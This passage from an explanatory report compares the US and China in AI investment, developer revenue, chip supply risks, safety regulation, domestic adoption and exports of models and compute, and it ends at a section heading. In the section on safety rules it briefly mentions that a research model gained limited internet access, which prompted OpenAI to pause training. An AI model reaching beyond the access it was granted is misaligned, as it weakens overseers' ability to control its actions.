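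Chinese companies have been held back by a shortage of chips as well as money. Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. This year, more chips from SMIC and access to chips abroad have allowed Chinese companies to spend more. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested about $31 billion in the first half of 2026, more than analysts had expected. Older comparisons based on Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years now understate Chinese investment.

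The boom is straining companies in both countries. Rhodium measured their free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investment. The five American companies in its comparison, including Oracle, had free cash flow of $191 billion in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. For Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, it fell from about $25 billion to slightly below zero.

American companies are borrowing to keep building. The same five borrowed a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares. A bond-market panic would therefore hurt American construction more, while a fall in share prices would hurt China more. Wang notes that China's main share index had fallen 12% this year by November.

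The Chinese government could invest if private money ran short, but Rhodium Group expects state investment to go mainly to chipmakers, not to the companies that develop frontier models. That would address China's most serious shortage, which is chips, but leave start-ups such as Moonshot dependent on private investors.

### What Chinese developers earn

Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table shows annualized AI revenue in September 2026, taken from Zhang's Chinese account of Epoch's research, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*.

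| Company | AI revenue, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The real gap is probably smaller. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover metered access to models and leave out much of what AI adds to their advertising and other businesses. In addition, Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy its models through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. But even if Anthropic's figure were half as large and the Chinese total twice as large, the two American companies would still earn more than three times as much.

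Chinese developers have many users. ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million monthly users. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in 2025 paid for them, much the same share as for ChatGPT, but they paid less. A basic subscription to MiniMax's video generator cost about $8 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies sell access to it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash in August 2026 and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Within a day, 12 competitors were selling access to it, and by mid-September 26 were, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's share of that use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

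Moonshot is trying to keep more of this money. Under the Kimi K3 licence, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year must reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3.

Revenue matters because it can pay for more compute. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has reached close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is less than its reported revenue. The Chinese developer Z.ai lost $680 million on revenue of $105 million in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Its revenue has since grown enormously, so low earnings in 2025 do not mean Chinese developers will always earn little. But American developers can currently pay for much more of their growth from revenue instead of relying on investors.

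### Chips, Taiwan and rare earths

Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supplies as America's. Its researchers used input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, to trace how chips move through the economy. They then modelled a loss of supplies from Taiwan and a break in trade between the United States and China.

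Tracing chips this way picks up dependence that direct purchases miss. Suppose a factory makes a $100 appliance using $2 of chips and a $20 control unit, and chips account for 30% of the control unit's price. The appliance then depends on

$2 + (0.30 × $20) = $8 of chips.

The tables extend this calculation to suppliers' suppliers. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses data that separate chips from other electronics, because dependence on chips is a different problem from dependence on screens or keyboards. China's large manufacturing sector probably explains much of its greater exposure.

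Bloomberg Economics also estimates that China would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States in the first year of a war over Taiwan, 11% compared with 6.6%, according to Insurance Journal (2026). However, a war would do much more than interrupt chip supplies.

The United States may be more exposed than China in AI itself. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped, the United States would lose most of its new AI chips, while Huawei could still get processors from SMIC on the Chinese mainland. The United States would keep its much larger stock of existing chips, so its compute lead would shrink gradually. Epoch's figure of 2.7 is therefore more useful for comparing the harm to the two economies than the harm to their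 AI.

China can disrupt American industry too. It processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, according to ARI. Their uses include strong magnets for motors and cooling equipment. China also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even a small share can matter if a factory has no other source for an essential material.

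In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By June Rubio was saying China had "cornered the market" and put the United States in a "crunch". Farrell and Abraham Newman wrote that Washington was easing its own threats to persuade other countries not to cripple important parts of the American economy. China announced much broader controls in October, then suspended them after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month.

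Washington may have had to make some of its 2025 concessions to get magnets, and a government with a different theory of the AI race might have made them too. That complicates the critics' argument, though they could still blame the administration for starting a tariff fight before it had secured other supplies.

The United States can reduce this dependence faster than China can replace ASML. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that full self-sufficiency in chips is unrealistic, but that mineral reserves, approved backup suppliers and some new capacity could greatly weaken China's leverage. Building rare-earth processing plants will take years, but Low and colleagues do not expect commercial Chinese EUV machines until the late 2030s.

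Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's industrial scale without allies. China has a huge protected home market and the factories to serve it, so companies elsewhere need a large market of their own to compete. Tariffs on allies make such a market harder to create.

### Safety rules and pauses

Many opponents of AI safety rules say the rules would hand China the lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who favours such rules, compares their cost with the American advantage in compute. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, which focus on safety policies, whistleblower protection, and tests of whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

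Alexander estimates that the tests would cost a large developer about $25 million, a tiny fraction of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies told him that the total burden, including staff time and delay, might be nearer 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for possible future rules, such as outside audits. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a 2% increase in costs leaves it with the equivalent of

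10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8 times as much.

His figure for GPT-6 was a guess, and it looks high for a single model, given that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on all its compute and infrastructure. But $25 million is also less than 0.1% of that spending, and ten times as much is still under 1%. Chip exports could matter far more. If China had received all the chips that Washington has licensed, the American advantage in new compute would have shrunk by at least a third.

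Delays matter as well as money. If the United States leads by four to nine months, a one-month delay takes away between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. The effect also depends on which work is delayed. A developer that holds back a finished model for testing can still use it to help build the next one, as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. Stopping training delays the next model too.

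OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The best models' scores on Epoch's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so 11 days of progress amounts to about 0.4 points. Other American developers could keep working. A pause of several months across the American industry could erase much of the country's lead, unless China agreed to pause too.

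A national-security order caused a longer interruption. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The 19-day withdrawal probably barely slowed Anthropic's research, but the episode supports the industry's complaint that unpredictable government decisions can do more harm than a rule companies can plan for.

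Some safety rules could even protect the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, which Chinese spies might try to steal. Alexander points out that chip-tracking technology, which many safety advocates want, would make smuggling harder.

The industry has a stronger case against rules on how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as Alexander describes it, would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A large developer can absorb such costs, but a small company might decide not to use AI at all, and more compute would not fix that. The protections may still be worth having, but they could slow adoption in a way that testing frontier models does not.

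American companies also face more uncertainty over copyright than Chinese ones. ARI counted at least 47 lawsuits over AI training data in the United States and about five in China, where the government can end such cases. American developers have kept their lead despite these suits, but a ruling that made them pay for most of their training data could change that.

Chipmakers also want fewer export controls. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimated that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and leave them less to spend on research. This could be a serious loss for companies that make ordinary chips, but it is a weak argument for loosening controls on AI chips, because Nvidia alone now takes in more than that every quarter.

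China's government also constrains companies, so counting only American rules makes China look freer than it is. Beijing restricts Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia chips, and Wang notes that their leaders have to fear the state.

### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition can limit the growth of computing capacity more directly than a safety law can. Residents near a proposed data centre may object to its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills, and their local government can stop the project by refusing a permit. Faster federal permits do little to help in that case. The developer can usually look for another site, but it may have to wait again for a grid connection.

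Public attitudes make this a bigger risk in the United States. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. He partly blames American developers, who have frightened people with talk of mass unemployment and human extinction.

Scattered refusals to allow new data centers are unlikely to end the United States' lead in compute. Even if opposition halved American investment this year, it would still be nearly three times China's. A national moratorium lasting several years would be much more serious, because China would keep adding chips while America's existing chips aged.

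The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has raised the possibility that American data centres will be built more slowly. Bloomberg Economics thinks a slowdown could harm China's economy more than it helped China strategically (Hsiao, 2026, *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports more than it gains*). Hardware exports have supported China's growth this year, and the boom in those exports depends on the construction of American data centres.

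## How far each country uses AI in its own economy

Chips and data centres do little for a country until people use the models that run on them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a major technology widely has mattered more to national power than inventing it. If he is right, leading in AI adoption matters more than being a few months ahead in model quality.

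### Ding's theory

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into most industries and work best once people reorganise around them. Electricity is the standard example. The first power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s. Many owners had first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

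An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting the profits before rivals catch up. White House officials who equate winning with market share are reasoning in a similar way. Ding compares the two theories across three industrial revolutions.

Britain pulled ahead of its European rivals between about 1780 and 1840. Cotton was its most spectacular industry, but Ding gives more weight to iron machinery, which spread through many trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and repair machines and adapt them to new jobs.

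The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914, although Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific of the new industries. American manufacturers were best at spreading the use of machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. They used these methods first for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

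Japan never overtook the United States, though many Americans in the 1980s expected it to. Japanese companies were then beating American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips. But computers spread further through American industry, which could hire from a larger pool of people trained in software.

The theory predicts that the main gains from AI will take decades and go to the country with the most competent engineers to fit models into banks, hospitals and factories. A monopoly on the best chips would matter less. Ding thought this favoured the United States. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, he called China "a fast follower" and said the belief that it was about to overtake America was an illusion. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he had argued in a 2023 paper that China was much worse at spreading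 technology than usually assumed. He made both judgements before China launched its current plan for AI adoption.

Three cases cannot prove a general law, and Ding is careful not to claim too much. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book does not try to explain everything about Britain's rise, only how technology helped if it was what drove that rise. One reviewer in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the theory "apolitical". That limits its use for AI, because governments decide which chips cross a border and which models a hospital may use.

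Wide use of AI does not by itself make a country a great power. Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore use AI, the highest shares in the world, according to ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). But both countries are far too small to rival the United States or China.

### If AI spreads faster than electricity did

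AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. A Microsoft report quoted in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) counts more than 1.2 billion users in under three years and calls AI the fastest-adopted technology in history. But this kind of count includes people who have used a chatbot only once, and it doesn't measure how far work has been reorganised around AI, which was the slow part of electrification.

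Software development is changing quickly. On GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, AI agents were involved in 83,000 proposed changes in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

AI may also help spread its own use. A model can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and an agent can operate programs made for people, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Dean Ball, who also worked on the AI Action Plan, writes in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that companies build "scaffolding", extra software that fits a model to a particular job, and may then find that the next generation of models works without it. In that case, the country with the best models would also find it easiest to spread them, and Ding's distinction between inventing a technology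 and using it would matter less.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Roughly,

gain to the economy = share of the economy using AI × improvement where it is in use.

If one country's models raise output by 10% in the fifth of its economy that uses them, its total output rises by 2%. If another country's weaker models raise output by 8% in two-fifths of its economy, its total output rises by 3.2%. The first country would gain more if its better models raised output by more than 16% where they are used. Gains that large are easy to imagine in programming, where a stronger model can take on whole projects, but harder to imagine on a production line, where an older model may spot a scratched part just as well.

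Ding's slow timetable is still plausible for work that needs new equipment or a regulator's approval, but it fits poorly with uses of AI that matter as soon as a few people adopt them, such as finding flaws in a rival's computer networks.

### What China is aiming at

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued the AI+ Initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its goal for 2035, which has no figure attached, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

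The percentage targets are less demanding than they look. Smart devices include AI phones and computers, internet-connected cars, household gadgets and wearables, so China could make much of the required progress as people replace old phones. The targets also do not specify whether 70% refers to people, companies or devices. A later plan for manufacturing, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, has a more concrete goal of selecting 1,000 companies as benchmarks.

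Chan, like Transformer, thinks Chinese policymakers are aiming for broad use of AI rather than AGI. He told Congress that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficient models, adoption and AI in physical machines. Ball sees much the same strategy: robots and other AI-equipped hardware, open-weight models close behind American ones, and immediate use in businesses, especially factories. He points out that a manufacturer that could never train its own model can use a free one as the "brain" of its machines.

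A reader of Ball's essay objected that Beijing did not plan the move to open-weight models. The reader said that DeepSeek started it and other Chinese developers copied it, which surprised officials as much as anyone. Ball calls AI adoption a core theme of the American plan too.

### Businesses

Between 17% and 20% of US businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to a survey the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Results from before November 2025 are not comparable because the bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, whereas it now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

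Counting firms makes AI use look rarer than it is, because most firms are small. If one firm with 90 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, only 10% of firms use AI, but half of all workers are at a firm that does. In the Census data, 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the firms by employment and found a share of 32%, though not everyone at those firms used AI. In a separate survey of individuals in November 2025, about 41% reported using generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

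More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers were using AI by June 2026, according to *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (People's Daily, 2026). "Larger" is an official category that starts at 20 million yuan in annual revenue, about $3 million.

That 30% is not comparable with America's 17% to 20%, which includes corner shops and small builders. The employment-weighted 32% gives more weight to big firms, but it also covers knowledge-intensive industries, which use AI most. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, does not explain what counts as using AI, and officials with adoption targets to meet have a reason to count generously. Chinese manufacturers may well be ahead of American ones, but showing this would require a survey of similar factories in both countries.

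### People

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June, according to *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (Xinhua, 2026). The figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) describes it as an estimate but gives no method, so it is unclear how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user.

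Microsoft's figures, by contrast, have shown higher AI use in the United States than in China. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, using data from Windows computers adjusted for other devices and internet access. It estimates that 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, which ranked the United States 21st in the world. An earlier edition put the United States at 26.3% and China at 15.4%.

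Microsoft's figure for China is probably much too low now. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. ByteDance's Doubao app alone has monthly users equal to 27% of the country's whole population. Microsoft's method may miss people in America too, since the 41% who reported using AI for work is higher than its figure for use of any kind.

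China certainly has more AI users than the United States, since the chatbot Doubao alone has more users than the United States has people. Whether a larger share of Chinese people than Americans use AI depends on how accurate the official estimate is.

Americans may be ahead in using AI at work. People's Daily reports that 32.5% of China's AI users use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. That is about 230 million people, or at most about 31% of China's roughly 730 million workers, since some of these users may not have jobs. The American figure is 41%, but it covers all kinds of work, so the real difference could be small.

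### Robots

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 354,000, or 59%. The United States installed nearly 38,500 that year, about a ninth as many, according to Li's Xinhua report *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (2026).

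These totals are comparable because the same body counts the same kind of machine in both countries. But China also has far more factory workers. The United States has 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to Robotics 24/7's *IFR report*, and China has 166, according to The Robot Report.

Many articles still use an older figure for China, 470, which appears in Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*. China did not scrap two-thirds of its robots, so the number of workers in the calculation must have changed. With 2,027,000 robots in use,

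2,027,000 ÷ 0.0470 ≈ 43 million workers

2,027,000 ÷ 0.0166 ≈ 122 million workers.

The larger figure for China's manufacturing workforce is much more realistic. China added far more robots than the United States in 2025, but based on that figure, it added about the same number per worker. China added about 29 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, while the United States, which has about 12.7 million such workers, added about 30.

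Robot counts are weak evidence of how much a country uses AI. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that repeat a programmed movement, such as welding a car door, and can do so without AI. Electronics factories, carmakers, and metal and machinery companies installed most of China's new industrial robots. Humanoid robots depend much more on AI, but Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, produced only a little over 5,000 in 2025, according to Chan.

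The counts are better evidence of how easily China could put AI into factories later. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that steers AI research towards physical uses, and Chinese companies already make the motors, batteries and sensors that robots need. Ball thinks America is probably behind in many important areas of robotics, and expects American robots to be smarter and Chinese ones stronger and more durable. Chan agrees that American companies lead in software, including for self-driving cars, but may struggle to match China's production. Ding's example of Japan is a reason for caution, because Japan led the world in factory robots while it failed to overtake the United States.

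### Public attitudes

The Stanford survey found more than twice as much optimism about AI in China as in the United States. Respondents in both countries answered the same question, which makes the comparison fairer than most of the others. However, international polls in China often reach mainly educated people in cities, and some respondents may not want to criticise a technology their government promotes.

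Public optimism about AI poorly predicts how many people use it. By Microsoft's measure, American use has kept rising although most Americans are not optimistic about AI. Optimism may, however, make it easier to bring AI into schools and hospitals.

### Which country is ahead

China has more people using AI and more factory automation than the United States, and it may also lead in using AI in manufacturing. The United States probably leads in software and office work. Besides the survey answers, the main evidence for this is that American developers earn much more revenue from AI. The revenue gap overstates the difference in use, because American developers also sell to foreign customers and Chinese prices are lower. The evidence on banks, hospitals and government offices is too weak to show which country leads.

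The next stage of AI adoption could depend on chips. Because agents can run for hours, meeting China's target for their use will require far more computing power than its 700 million users need for chatting. If businesses come to rely on agents, the American lead in computing power could become a lead in adoption, unless Chinese developers can make their agents run on much less computing power.

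## Whose AI the rest of the world uses

American companies supply most of the chips and cloud services that other countries use for AI, while Chinese developers supply most of the free models that people download. The American suppliers have more power over their customers, because a customer who loses a cloud service has to stop work, while one with a downloaded model can carry on.

### What a supplier can do to its customers

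A supplier's most direct power is to cut off access. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, foreign companies lost access to both models until July. OpenAI soon imposed its own restrictions. A month later, Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' use of some advanced Chinese AI, according to Al Majalla.

A supplier may also see its customers' data, because requests to a hosted model pass through the supplier's computers. France argued for years over keeping a national collection of health data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, because critics feared the US government could access it there. France eventually switched to a domestic company, according to Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026).

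Influence over standards works more slowly. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a health ministry buying American diagnostic tools also adopts American privacy and security standards, and that this choice is nearly impossible to reverse. The French case suggests that a rich country can reverse such a choice, though slowly.

Cloud contracts give a supplier the most control. IFP, in its advice to the Commerce Department on AI exports, points out that an American cloud company can check who its customers are, record roughly how they use its computers and cut them off. In IFP's view, a company that sells chips gives up visibility and control once the chips leave the country. This slightly overstates the loss, since the seller's government can refuse to license the newer chips the buyer will want in a few years, though a refusal would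 take years to hurt the buyer.

An open-weight model gives its developer much less control than either. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, everyone with a copy of Qwen could keep using it. Chinese developers also don't know what users do with their copies, as Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The developer keeps some influence, because users want the next version and because its training choices affect how the model answers political questions. It has far more influence over customers who send requests to its own servers. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from such customers abroad, and they are as exposed to a cut-off as Anthropic's customers were in June.

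### Downloads

Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish open-weight models, counts each model's downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. European models had 163 million. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives larger totals for 2025, with 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models and 1.7 billion for American ones, but the ratio is also about 1.6 to one.

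These download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which need little hardware. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as everything published by six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

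American companies do better with large models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with the usual number for models of its size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super drew 17 to 20 times the usual number, while DeepSeek V3.2 drew fewer than usual. American developers can evidently win users when they choose to publish open-weight models.

Download totals also include downloads by people in China, whose use of Chinese models is not an export. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) offers a way to separate users in China from those elsewhere. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of AI models and trained software to identify articles whose authors had used a model rather than only mentioned one. There were about 157,000 such articles.

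Articles that relied on a single family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose. Among such articles from the first half of 2026, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model. Among those whose authors had no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used other open-weight models. The remaining 72% or so used closed models, which are mostly American.

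Dunivin's results suggest that a good part of the Chinese lead in downloads comes from within China. However, scientists are not typical customers, and their articles reflect choices made months before publication.

### OpenRouter

The other common source of evidence is OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many models through one account. Four of its six most-used models were Chinese in April 2026, according to Graylin. In the week to November 22, six of the top nine were Chinese. Those six handled 111 trillion of the site's 210 trillion tokens, and Chinese models led for the 30th week in a row, as reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. Models further down the list handled the other 80 trillion, so the Chinese lead across the whole site could be much smaller than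 the roughly six-to-one lead within the top nine.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they use the site to compare models and prices. A large company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy access directly from the developer or through a cloud company, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include the tokens it uses that way.

Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of users. By November, AI agents were sending 79% of the tokens on the site, up from 19% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent may reread its own work hundreds of times during one task, so it can use more tokens than many people asking questions. Programmers have good reason to give this work to the cheapest model that can do it. One DeepSeek model handled 31% of the tokens in that November week.

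The ranking is different when measured by spending. OpenRouter's customers spend the most on coding, where Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the money and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to an article on a Chinese state website, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026).

### Businesses, clouds and chips

Many Western companies build on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* estimates that most American AI start-ups use Chinese open-weight models somewhere in their products. This is an investor's estimate rather than an official statistic, but there are well-known examples. The American coding company Cursor announced that it had trained its own model, Composer 2, which turned out to be Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with further training.

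This kind of use earns Chinese developers little. If MiniMax still got 70% of its revenue abroad in September 2026, its foreign sales were running at about $560 million a year, roughly half a percent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The American lead is much clearer in data centres. By 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of those data centres, according to IFP. Chinese companies have much less to offer, since they own about 5% of the world's AI compute and rent some of what they use from American companies.

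China has barely begun to export AI chips. Huawei's plans to sell them worldwide have been shelved, so a Chinese model used in Brazil or Kenya will usually run on American chips. DeepSeek designs its models to run on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. Bruegel thinks this makes it easier for programmers to try Huawei's hardware, which could help Huawei abroad once it has chips to spare.

### The American AI Exports Program

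The Trump administration wants to make this position last. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies put together packages of chips, data, models, security and applications. The government promotes the packages it selects, reviews their export licences faster and helps the companies apply for federal loans and insurance.

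Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department selected the first 33 packages, which American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers as a "menu". A second track, for companies that want help with a single deal, opened for applications on November 30, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Selection does not guarantee any sales, and it is too early to expect many.

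Just Security doubted in June that the programme would change much. The Commerce Department had not told companies which countries it most wanted to reach, so they were likely to propose deals they would have made anyway. The first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already bought from American companies. Salesforce, one of the 33 selected, says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology.

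The deals that most need government help may also be bad investments. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, but the project has reportedly stalled. IFP treats it as a warning against building more capacity than customers will use.

The programme's funding is also limited. The two agencies likely to finance it have about $305 billion to commit over six years, and they also have to pay for roads, mines and power stations. Four American companies planned to spend more than twice that amount on data centres in 2026 alone.

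The programme must also reassure buyers who fear dependence. IFP advises American officials to stop talking about "dominance" abroad and to offer confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. CNAS (2026) warns that this costs too much for some countries and suggests that the programme pay part of the difference. Confidential computing would have answered one French objection to Azure, since it makes data harder to read, but it cannot stop a supplier from ending the service.

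### The Gulf deals

The Gulf states have little of this reluctance. They have money, energy and land for data centres, and they want chips. Trump announced large AI deals there in May 2025, but chip deliveries were slow at first.

The latest agreement is with Qatar. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies will operate up to 200,000 of them in Qatari data centres, and Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can have the other 100,000. The companies must control who enters the buildings, who uses the chips remotely and who their customers are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will check that they comply.

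The total is about a third of what the department licensed for China, and about 5% of the chips that Nvidia was likely to make in 2026. Who runs the chips matters more to the American lead. American operators run 200,000 of them and can cut off customers whenever Washington tells them to, but QAI could keep running its 100,000 even if relations worsened. The deal therefore carries some risk that the chips will end up serving China, as critics such as Mowshowitz feared in 2025, though much less than selling to Chinese companies directly would.

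### Whether American policy has driven buyers away

The timing of the shift to Chinese models does not support critics' expectation that tariffs, the June withdrawal and the November licence rule will push foreign customers towards China. The 30-week run on OpenRouter began in the week of April 27, more than six weeks before Anthropic withdrew its models. Developers began building more of their own models on Qwen after Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, before Trump returned to office. Lambert and Brand attribute the shift to a series of strong Chinese releases.

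The June withdrawal may have done damage that takes longer to appear. A company that builds on an American model now knows that Washington can remove it overnight, and can guard against this by keeping an open-weight model in reserve. According to an analysis in Just Security, India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because the United States has moved away from predictable export rules. Yet governments were worrying about foreign suppliers well before June, as France's long argument over its health data shows. China may not look much safer as a supplier if its officials carry out the restrictions they were discussing in July.

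Tariffs are probably not a direct cause, because the United States charges them on imports, not on the AI it sells abroad. But they may make allied governments less willing to depend on Washington. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The programme suggests that officials saw a need to make that trade easier.

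The November rule is only weeks old, so lost sales would not show yet. But it conflicts with the Exports Program. The rule requires licences for Brazil and Indonesia, two of the countries where IFP thinks American and Chinese companies are competing hardest and federal money could do the most good. Because the rule exempts American-owned companies, a Brazilian company can still easily rent chips from an American cloud but will find it harder to own them. That suits Washington, but Brazil may want to avoid this kind of dependence.

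The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns that countries tolerating evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they buy.

So far there is more evidence that governments are worried than that American companies have lost customers. Chip buyers have no alternative while Huawei cannot supply them, so if American policy is driving customers away, the effect should appear first among buyers of models, who can switch to Chinese ones. But OpenRouter's rankings and Hugging Face's downloads are not enough on their own to establish that effect, because cheap and capable Chinese models would have attracted users anyway.

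### What the middle powers have

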